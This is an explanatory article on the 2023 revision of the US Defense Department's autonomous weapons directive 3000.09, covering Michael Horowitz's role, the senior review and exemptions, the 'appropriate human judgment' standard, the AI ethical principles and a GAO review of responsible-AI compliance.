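# Michael Horowitz and the 2023 Revision of the Pentagon's Directive on Autonomous Weapons (DoD Directive 3000.09)

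## Why the Pentagon reopened its autonomous weapons policy, and what Horowitz did

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's internal policy on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. The department, which the current administration also calls the Department of War, first issued the policy on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist on leave from the University of Pennsylvania, led the revision. The current version covers weapons from design and purchase through testing to use in the field. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or mines.

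The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Program* (2016), the rulebook in force during the revision, defines a directive as a document that sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority. Detailed procedures belong in lower-ranking instructions and manuals. Apart from the charters of particular offices, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary of Defense may approve a directive. Directive 3000.09 binds every part of the department, including the military services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands that run operations. It is not a statute, so the department can rewrite or cancel it without a vote of Congress. Offices must check every year that their directives still match the law and the policies of the sitting administration.

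Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, according to the Center for a New American Security's introduction to Scharre (2023). He later became director of studies at the center, a Washington think tank. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the 2012 directive. Its stated purpose, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was to reduce the likelihood and the harm of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", roughly meaning attacks on people or things that those in charge did not mean to strike. The worry was more about a weapon malfunctioning, meeting conditions its designers did not foresee, or falling under an outsider's control than about a commander misusing it on purpose.

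The 2012 directive relied mainly on engineering and training to reduce that risk. Developers had to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon had to finish an engagement within the time its operators intended, or else stop or ask for further human input. Operators needed controls they could understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. Certain weapons also needed approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. The department amended the text in May 2017, but only to correct office titles and references, so the 2012 policy remained unchanged for a decade.

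### Horowitz and the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office

On 7 April 2022 Perry World House (2022), the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, announced that its director, Horowitz, was taking leave to head a new Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy. Horowitz had studied how armed forces adopt new technology. His 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, developed the idea of "adoption capacity", a military's ability to put new technologies and tactics into use. He had also written on the ethics of autonomous weapons and had been a fellow in the Pentagon's policy office in 2013.

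He described the origin of that office in a January 2024 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, 2024). Colin Kahl, then Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, created the office to bring together policy work on AI and autonomy, directed energy (such as lasers), biotechnology and hypersonic weapons. Kahl's staff wanted a larger role in speeding up the military's use of such technologies. The title page of Horowitz's written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Hypersonic Weapons in the Context of the National Defense Strategy* (2023), places the office under Strategy, Plans and Capabilities, a branch of the under secretary's organisation.

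Horowitz told CSIS that his office took the lead on what the department wanted AI for and how that fitted the National Defense Strategy, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had the task of getting AI into use. In remarks that Military Times reported in 2022, he said that some types of weapon need scrutiny beyond the department's ordinary checks, and that his office would manage policy for some of those extra reviews. Directive 3000.09 sets up a review of this kind.

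At the Nexus 22 symposium in May 2022, Horowitz said his office's top priority was to better integrate emerging capabilities, especially AI (Breaking Defense, *‘Responsible speed’*, 2022). He said the United States should act with "responsible speed". Ethics and strategic stability had to be part of the work, but "we just can't let that stop us from being faster." So the official in charge of revising the weapons policy put adopting technology first, and he thought rules could help with it.

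In July 2023, six months after the new directive appeared, the department merged his office with the Force Development Office, which leads the policy staff's work on the defence budget and long-range planning guidance. Horowitz told CSIS that his staff had been working mostly on how the future force could absorb new technology, and that the merger put this work where the department plans its spending. He became the first deputy assistant secretary for the combined office, which also took on AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom. He left in August 2024 and returned to the University of Pennsylvania (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*). Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz* and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. Michael C. Horowitz* (March 2026) both list him as director of Perry World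 House, Richard Perry Professor, and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

### The ten-year rule and the road to January 2023

The revision started with a deadline. Under the Department of Defense rules that applied in 2022, an office had to reissue a directive as it neared the tenth anniversary of its publication, or cancel it if the department no longer needed it. If a document was published after 25 March 2012, as 3000.09 was, the department's publications staff could begin cancelling it on the anniversary unless someone had approved an extension. An amended directive kept its original date, so the 2017 corrections to 3000.09 did not extend the deadline.

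That put the deadline at 21 November 2022. The publications staff also sent each office a quarterly list of documents falling due within the next eighteen months. By that arithmetic 3000.09 should have been on the list by July 2021, nine months before Horowitz arrived, and whoever took his job would have had to deal with it. (The rule has since softened. In the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the successor rulebook of January 2026, an office "should" reissue a directive at ten years, where the older wording was "must".)

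Horowitz raised the subject publicly at Nexus 22 on 17 May 2022, about a month into the job. He explained the ten-year requirement and called this "actually an opportune time" to look at the directive again. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* lists the changes he cited since 2012: the department had founded a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adopted ethical principles for AI, and then reorganised its AI work under a new chief office. He avoided promising too much, saying that there was a lot the 2012 directive did not contain, but also a lot it should not contain. He also confirmed that no part of the department had yet put a weapon through the full review the 2012 directive required.

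A week later he gave more detail in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon*. He said his instinct on entering the process was that the "fundamental approach in the directive remains sound", though after a decade some updates and clarifications might help. One of his examples was an outdated approval requirement. The 2012 review needed approval from three officials, including the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, a post that no longer existed because the department had since split it between two under secretaries.

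Outside the government, Lauren Kahn made a fuller case for rewriting the policy in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2022. She recalled that when the department wrote the original, researchers at Stanford and Google were only just getting an algorithm to recognise cats without labelled pictures. She wanted the new version to refer directly to the department's AI principles and to set out the new offices' roles in the review. The 2023 directive incorporates the principles and gives the new AI office duties in testing and evaluation.

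Inside Defense reported in January 2023 that Horowitz was leading the update, and DefenseScoop later credited him with "a major role", but the Pentagon's rules for directives spread the decisions across the department. The responsible office, here the office of the Under Secretary for Policy, circulates a draft to every component with a stake in it. Each component can agree, agree with comments, or formally object. The drafters must try to resolve the objections, and unresolved ones can go to the Deputy Secretary. Horowitz said in May 2022 that he expected contributions from the services, the Joint Staff and the new AI office, and that far more parties were interested than in 2012.

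Several of the main elements also predated his appointment. The basic design came from Scharre's working group and Carter, and the AI principles came from a memorandum that the Secretary of Defense issued in February 2020. Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary, made the final decision, and her approval took effect on 25 January 2023, about two months after the ten-year mark.

### The reasons he gave

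On the day of release Horowitz briefed reporters. One aim, he told them, was "clarifying the language to ensure a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon", a remark that appears in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. A year later, at CSIS, he was blunter about what the misunderstanding had been. He called the revision "mostly a good governance move". People outside the department who followed the issue thought that it "was maybe building killer robots in the basement". Inside, there was confusion about what the 2012 directive required, and some officials believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons with certain characteristics, or even all of them. He wanted the new version to make plain what the policy allowed. (It bans no type of weapon, a point he made on both occasions.)

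Horowitz's 2024 account is vivid, but it is his recollection of his own work a year after the event. In May 2022 he talked mainly about timing, AI and outdated offices. But he also mentioned clarifications then, and by the January 2023 briefing he listed a common understanding among his aims, so he did not invent the motive afterwards.

Some independent evidence suggests that the 2012 text was easy to misread. Breaking Defense wrote in May 2022 that the US military operated no weapon that met the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. But the 2012 directive exempted human-supervised autonomous weapons from the senior approval if they defended bases or vehicles with people in them. The military could therefore have had autonomous weapons even though none had gone through the full review.

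There is less evidence that insiders were confused. The review went unused for a decade, which could be because officials thought such weapons were prohibited and so proposed none. But it could also be because nobody had a suitable weapon to submit, and Kahn described the technology as not yet mature. Horowitz was in a position to hear what his colleagues believed, and there is no particular reason to doubt him, but he did not say how many of them thought the weapons were prohibited or whether any programme stalled as a result.

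His other reasons are easier to check. AI was a distant prospect in 2012 but had since become a central part of the department's plans, and he told reporters that the new directive took account of a "dramatic, expanded vision" of its role in future operations. He distinguished AI from autonomy, since a weapon can select targets without using AI and most military AI has nothing to do with weapons. But he wanted the directive to state that the department's general AI policies apply to autonomous weapons that use AI. The department's organisation had also changed. The 2023 text names the two under secretaries who took over the duties of the abolished post, gives duties to the AI office, and sets up a working group to prepare the papers for senior officials.

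At CSIS he also brought up the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links that drones depend on. Autonomy is one answer to jamming, because a drone that can operate by itself is still useful after it loses its link. The Department of Defense's official announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed the update to changes in the department, changes in the world, and the requirement to reissue directives within a set period.

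Horowitz consistently described the change as small. He told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", and Inside Defense quoted him as describing "minor clarifications and refinements". When Horowitz (2024) listed the highlights of his time in office for his university, in *Q&A*, he included an international declaration on military AI and a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, but did not mention the directive. An official has an interest in playing down changes to a sensitive policy, so a critic's agreement carries more weight than his own description. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the new directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, but agreed that it "revises, but does not radically change" the 2012 policy.

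## Which weapons need special approval, and how the approval works

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator must select the targets. An autonomous weapon can select its own, while a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The definitions depend on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication, according to *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing paper for Congress.

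A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on.

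An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. Its operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but if the operator does nothing, the weapon selects a target and attacks it.

An operator who selects a "specific target group" does not have to select each target in it. The 2012 directive used the term without defining it. The 2023 glossary limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) called this the most significant clarification in the directive, because the undefined term had caused "considerable confusion" about how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon could have.

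The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (by laser or wire, for example), unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. A surveillance drone is therefore outside the directive until someone arms it.

### The four exemptions

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless the department intends to use it in one of a few ways. The Department of Defense text exempts four categories:

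- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack

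Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the exempt categories include only weapons that target "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. Exempt weapons still go through the department's ordinary purchasing process and are subject to the directive's rules on testing, legal review and human judgment.

Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, must also ensure the department's acquisition guidance requires offices to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review. Offices should do this before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compared this requirement to adding a box to check. Under the old policy, a weapon could go through the acquisition process without anyone having to consider whether it needed senior review.

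### The senior review, step by step

To develop a weapon outside these exemptions, a military service, defence agency or Special Operations Command sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The directive routes these requests to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the post Horowitz held when the text was published.

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

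The glossary defines when formal development and fielding begin. In a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. In other programmes, it begins after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so a service can explore an idea and try out early versions before it needs special approval.

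At the first stage the officials look mainly at the design and at plans. They must verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force
- the weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend, or else stop or get further operator input
- the design and the planned way of using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets
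- the design minimises failures, including those that tampering or a cyberattack could cause
- there are plans for realistic testing
- if the weapon uses AI, there are plans to follow the DoD AI Ethical Principles
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review

The limit on area and the check on risks to non-targets are new. Scharre concluded from the limits on time and area that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without bounds.

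Before a weapon is fielded, demonstrations must have shown the officials that crews can use it with appropriate judgment and within the law of war. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that programmers can change the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Safety and cybersecurity features must be in place, along with training, clear controls and monitoring that can detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use. Any AI must be consistent with the principles, and the lawyers must have finished a full legal review.

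The directive's requirements allow for some failures. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging targets.

An approved weapon that is later modified needs a new review, at both stages, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the rule also applies to an ordinary weapon that gains an autonomous function and falls outside the exemptions, even if it has been in service for years. There is no measure of "substantially", which leaves room for argument about when weapons whose software changes often need a new review.

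Services can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might come up. The group's members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, the department's director of operational testing, and several parts of the Joint Staff. The group also supports the senior officials during the review, but it has no power to approve or reject a weapon.

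The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the three under secretaries, or the Vice Chairman, may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers.

Under a law Congress has since passed, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration. The committees learn of a waiver after it is issued and cannot block it through this procedure. A Senate committee has also approved text that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

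### Five invented cases

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review. A weapon does not need it if a previous approval covers the weapon, if the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, or if it fits another exemption. The senior officials review all other weapons, and a weapon they do not approve cannot proceed.

A gun that defends an occupied base by selecting and shooting down incoming missiles is autonomous, even if an operator watches and can stop it. With that supervision, however, the gun is exempt from special approval because missiles are materiel and the attack leaves little time to react.

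Suppose the base commander wants the same gun to fire on people who approach the fence. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that applies lethal force to people, so this use needs senior review. If an operator selected each person before the gun fired, the gun would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is not limited to those used against materiel.

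In a third case, an operator sends a group of drones against one formation of tanks that scouts have located. The drones may work out their own route and decide which of them hits which tank. The operator has selected a specific target group, so the drones are semi-autonomous and exempt.

If the operator instead tells the drones to search an area and destroy any tank of a certain model, the drones select which tanks to attack. They need review because a model of tank is not a specific target group and the attack is not local defence. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, is an early example of a weapon that hunts a type of target. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

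Suppose those tank-hunting drones pass both stages of review, and the service then wants them to hunt mobile missile launchers as well. If the new target set differs substantially from what the officials approved, the modified drones need a new review before formal development and another before fielding.

### The formation that scatters

During the 90 days that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War to update the directive, Tan proposed a case that is much harder to classify. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. May the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

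Arguably they may, because the operator selected those tanks and they are still the same tanks. This argument holds if the drones can tell those tanks from others nearby. If they cannot, they are looking for any tank of the right kind within an area, and under the glossary, a type of target is not a specific target group. Tan thinks the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. He also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the target would be responsible if the drones then violated the law of war.

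The 2023 glossary makes the problem a little worse. It defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or group for engagement, but it also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets. A drone that picks out a tank under some trees could be selecting a target or only identifying a potential one. The 2012 glossary defined selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which more clearly separated recognising a tank from deciding to attack it.

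Another part of the directive partly resolves this. It requires semi-autonomous weapons, like autonomous ones, to stay within the commander's intended limits, or else stop or ask for instructions. If the commander meant to strike the tanks only while they were together, the drones should break off or ask. But a commander might well want the drones to pursue the tanks after they scatter, and the rule does not settle whether drones that do so are autonomous. Designers need to know long before any battle whether a pursuit function will send the weapon to senior review. Tan is right that the definition should address such cases.

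He also points to weapons that could act autonomously but that their users choose to operate semi-autonomously. His example is the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Such a weapon can fit both of the directive's definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets but semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. The flow chart goes by intended use, so the weapon could avoid review as long as the department intends only the semi-autonomous use. Commanders may not later switch to a use outside the exemptions without specific approval, so the safeguard depends partly on their following that rule in the field.

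A more ambitious criticism concerns software that directs many weapons at once. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still read the definition as referring to the drone or missile, while the software that assigns targets may soon make the real decision. They would extend the definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether inside a munition or commanding one. This would remove a real doubt about whether such software is covered, because the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. But if software selects a target and a drone attacks it with no operator involved, the two together would already seem to be an autonomous weapon system.

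### What changed from 2012

The basic definitions and the two-stage review come from the 2012 directive. The main differences in these parts of the policy are as follows.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Person who selects targets | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
| Approval before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman |
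| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman |
| Exempt supervised defence | Bases with people in them; vehicles with people aboard, using onboard weapons | Also networked weapons located elsewhere, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Must not select new targets | No specific rule |
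| Request for a waiver | The three approving officials | Any one of four officials |
| Legal review | Exempt from waiver | No exception in the waiver clause |
| Help with the process | None specified | Flow chart and working group |

Removing the word "human" from the definition changes nothing, since both glossaries define an operator as a person. (The Congressional Research Service's 2026 paper still quotes the definition with "human" in it.) The switch from "shall" to "will" throughout the text is probably harmless too. At a briefing that Human Rights Watch attended, a Pentagon official said the reason was the department's style guide, which does tell drafters not to use "shall".

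Human Rights Watch was more worried about the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 directive defined this as a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 version replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against". The organisation feared that the new wording would leave out indirect harm, such as the effects of damaged infrastructure on civilians. The official replied that the department wanted to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, because both versions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

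The wider exemptions make more practical difference. In 2012 a supervised weapon defending a base or vehicle was exempt only if it was with the people it protected, where, Scharre notes, someone could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. Now it can be elsewhere on a network. The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is new, and it is broader than the one for defending people because it doesn't require the weapon to be for local defence against fast or massed attacks.

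The flow chart and working group fixed a more basic problem, the lack of instructions for getting a review. Scharre, who led the drafting in 2012, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the old directive required a review but "didn't explain how to do the process", or even whom to contact. Kahn wrote that some leaders in the department took the review for a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to developing autonomous systems. She named none of them, but her account supports what Horowitz later said about confusion inside the Pentagon.

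The 2023 directive dropped a rule on lost communications. The 2012 version required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets if its link to the operator failed, though it could still finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected. In Tan's description, Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, worked roughly this way, with operators choosing the final target groups and the drones able to carry on after losing the radio signal.

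The new directive still provides part of the protection in the deleted 2012 rule. If the department intends a drone to choose its own targets when its link fails, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior review unless another exemption applies. But the 2012 rule also covered unintended behaviour, which the new directive addresses only through general requirements. Weapons must be designed to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming and poor communications, and must stop or get operator input when an engagement cannot go as intended. Scharre, who commented only on the changes he thought most significant, did not mention the deletion. It deserves some attention because jamming has become common in Ukraine.

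The 2023 directive widened the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the senior review, but a waiver does not remove the need for a legal review. The 2012 clause let the Deputy Secretary waive every requirement of the senior review except the legal review. The 2023 clause has no such exception, so a waiver can cover the legal checks at both stages. The waiver does not extend to paragraph 2.9.c, which requires the services and defence agencies to have lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. A waiver can therefore remove the senior officials' duty to verify that a legal review has taken place, and perhaps the General Counsel's part in that review.

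## What the directive asks of human judgment and of AI

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not it needs senior review, must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from the 2012 directive, and neither version defines it. The 2023 glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "operating state", but not this phrase.

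A gun that shoots down missiles by itself can meet the standard if people have made informed decisions about where to put it, when to switch it on and what limits to set. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot, which would rule out every autonomous weapon. Several people may share the judgment, at different times. The directive requires appropriate care from everyone who authorises or directs the use of a weapon, or who operates it.

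The US government has defended the open wording as deliberate. In a 2018 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, it argued that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even the functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service's briefing paper adds that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control.

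This argument does show that one rule will not fit all weapons. A ship's crew attacked by a dozen missiles on the open sea has seconds to respond, and there are probably few civilians nearby. If someone had to approve each interception, the ship might sink. A drone that hunts vehicles in a town poses a much greater risk to bystanders, and its crew usually has more time. But the Pentagon could still have set different minimum levels of human judgment for different kinds of weapon, and the directive does not.

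### What gives the standard its content

In practice the standard depends on the requirements around it, most importantly the rule that a weapon must stop or request input if it cannot keep to its users' limits on time and area. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a particular valley for half an hour. The commander can judge what is likely to be in the valley then. If the drone strays into the next valley, or arrives three hours late, that judgment no longer covers what the drone may hit.

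The directive sets no maximum time or area. A commander may intend a long search over a wide area, and the longer and wider the search, the less the commander can know in advance about what the weapon will find. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply, but this part of the directive requires only that the weapon stay within the limits its users chose.

Operators must also be able to understand the weapon. The directive requires controls that make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does, along with feedback on the system's status. An operator who wrongly believes that a weapon will wait for confirmation could start an attack by accident. The glossary lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure.

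The military services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment. They must review that training periodically, so that crews and commanders know what the weapon can and cannot do when an enemy interferes with it. The legal review of a purchase or modification covers domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

Human Rights Watch objected that the directive is unclear about what an appropriate level of human judgment is and who decides. The complaint about who decides is only partly right. When a weapon needs senior review, the officials who approve it decide. The services design exempt weapons and certify their operators, so they largely judge their own work. The complaint about what is appropriate is harder to answer, because two sets of officials could apply the same words to the same weapon and reach different conclusions.

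### Judgment or control

Many advocates of a treaty prefer the term "meaningful human control" and would forbid the use of force without it. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

The difference between judgment and control matters most when a long time passes between the decision and the attack. A commander might study an area in the morning, approve a type of target and launch a weapon that strikes in the afternoon. The commander has exercised judgment, but nobody has looked at the particular target, and perhaps nobody could have called the weapon back. A standard that permits this guarantees too little for someone who wants human control.

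One reply is that armed forces already use weapons this way. A crew may program a cruise missile long before it lands and cannot know everything that will happen at the target in the meantime. A second reply is that an operator can physically control a weapon and still exercise little judgment, for example with two seconds to press a button and only a computer's recommendation to go on.

The second reply is effective against a rule that requires only that a human fire the weapon, but Human Rights Watch wants both human judgment and human control. The first reply is weaker than it looks because the crew launching a cruise missile normally chooses a particular target, while an autonomous weapon may find one that nobody knew about. This difference matters less when the weapon is held to tighter limits on time and area.

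Horowitz had worked on the rival term, "meaningful human control," well before he joined the Pentagon office. In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, he and Scharre proposed that it has three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with their training, let them control it effectively. The directive's rules on interfaces, testing and training closely resemble the third component. The directive addresses the second less fully, since it does not say how much anyone must know about a particular target before an attack.

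The 2023 revision moved the directive further from the word "control". The 2012 version called for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the new version dropped those words. At a briefing attended by Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official said that the change was for technical accuracy and that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The official thought it "cleaner" to keep only the requirement for judgment. The 2023 text still requires protection against unauthorised parties who interfere with a weapon. The deletion is consistent with the position of US diplomats, who had repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international meetings.

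### What the Pentagon must test

Commanders can judge how to use a weapon only if they can predict what it will do, so the standard depends heavily on testing. The directive requires verification and validation, which roughly means checking that engineers built the system to its specification and that it suits its purpose. In the realistic trials against an adaptive enemy, testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed but that arises when parts of the system interact. These rules apply no matter which purchasing process is used for the weapon.

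Weapons that use AI face additional tests. Testers must confirm that the AI is as robust as its design requirements specify, and that programmers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms using new input data. For instance, if an enemy starts covering its tanks with a new material, a recognition system may need new data within days.

Testing continues after the first operational trials. The director of operational testing can order testers to collect data from the weapon, and any later change must be tested to show that it has not weakened critical safety features. The testers must also identify new "operating states". In a simple drone, these might be searching, tracking and attacking. If a software update lets the drone go straight from searching to attacking, the director may order new tests of the whole system, even if each state works as before.

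Human Rights Watch noted that the 2012 procedures sought to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the 2023 policy uses "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times and was not in the original. The new wording is weaker but more accurate about what a test can establish, since no finite set of trials covers everything an enemy might do. The 2023 section on testing still uses "ensure". A bigger weakness is that the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the numbers, if there are any, are in other documents.

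### The five AI principles

The 2012 directive had no provisions specific to AI. The 2023 version includes the full text of the five DoD AI Ethical Principles and requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with them, from design through use. In remarks published by the Air Force's Air Education and Training Command, Horowitz said that NATO's principles were "very similar" and that the similarity was no accident.

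Some of the principles are much easier to test than others.

| Principle | Main requirement | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible | Who holds responsibility, and whether crews can predict the weapon's behaviour |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Whether error rates differ between groups or settings |
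| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data | Whether the records exist and an outsider can follow them |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and testing within them lasts its whole life | How often it fails within those uses |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it | Whether it stops when told to, and how quickly |

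Reliability is the easiest principle to test, but it covers only the weapon's defined uses, and an enemy will try to push the weapon outside them. A stop command is also easy to test on a range. In combat, jamming may block the command, and the weapon would then have to rely on limits set before launch. The "responsible" principle is the hardest to test because it repeats the undefined word "appropriate".

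The directive requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) to work with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to write "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the principles. The CDAO also issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, monitors that AI, and advises the Secretary of Defense about it.

Weapons must also be consistent with the department's 2022 Responsible AI strategy, which sets out how to put the principles into practice. DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* lists the strategy's six tenets as governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. The strategy divides these into 64 lines of effort for different offices.

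### How far projects follow the guidelines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that programme. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, concluded that the CDAO had supported Responsible AI since 2022 but faced problems with collaboration and staffing.

GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each between 12 June and 14 August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the 10 parts, which include Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and every military service except the Coast Guard. The projects included automatic target recognition, but not all were weapons. CDAO officials counted 378 AI projects across the department in February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. GAO cautioned that a sample of 10 cannot show how common any problem is.

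NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that most of the project teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. However, four of the 10 respondents said that none of their project's requirements were aligned with the tenets. Seven said that the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

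Finding risks early is part of the purpose, so the six who found them are not necessarily a bad sign. The four projects without matching requirements are more worrying. Testers check a system against its requirements, so if none reflects the principles, a project can pass all its tests without anyone examining whether it follows them. Some projects were at an early stage, though, and may have added requirements since.

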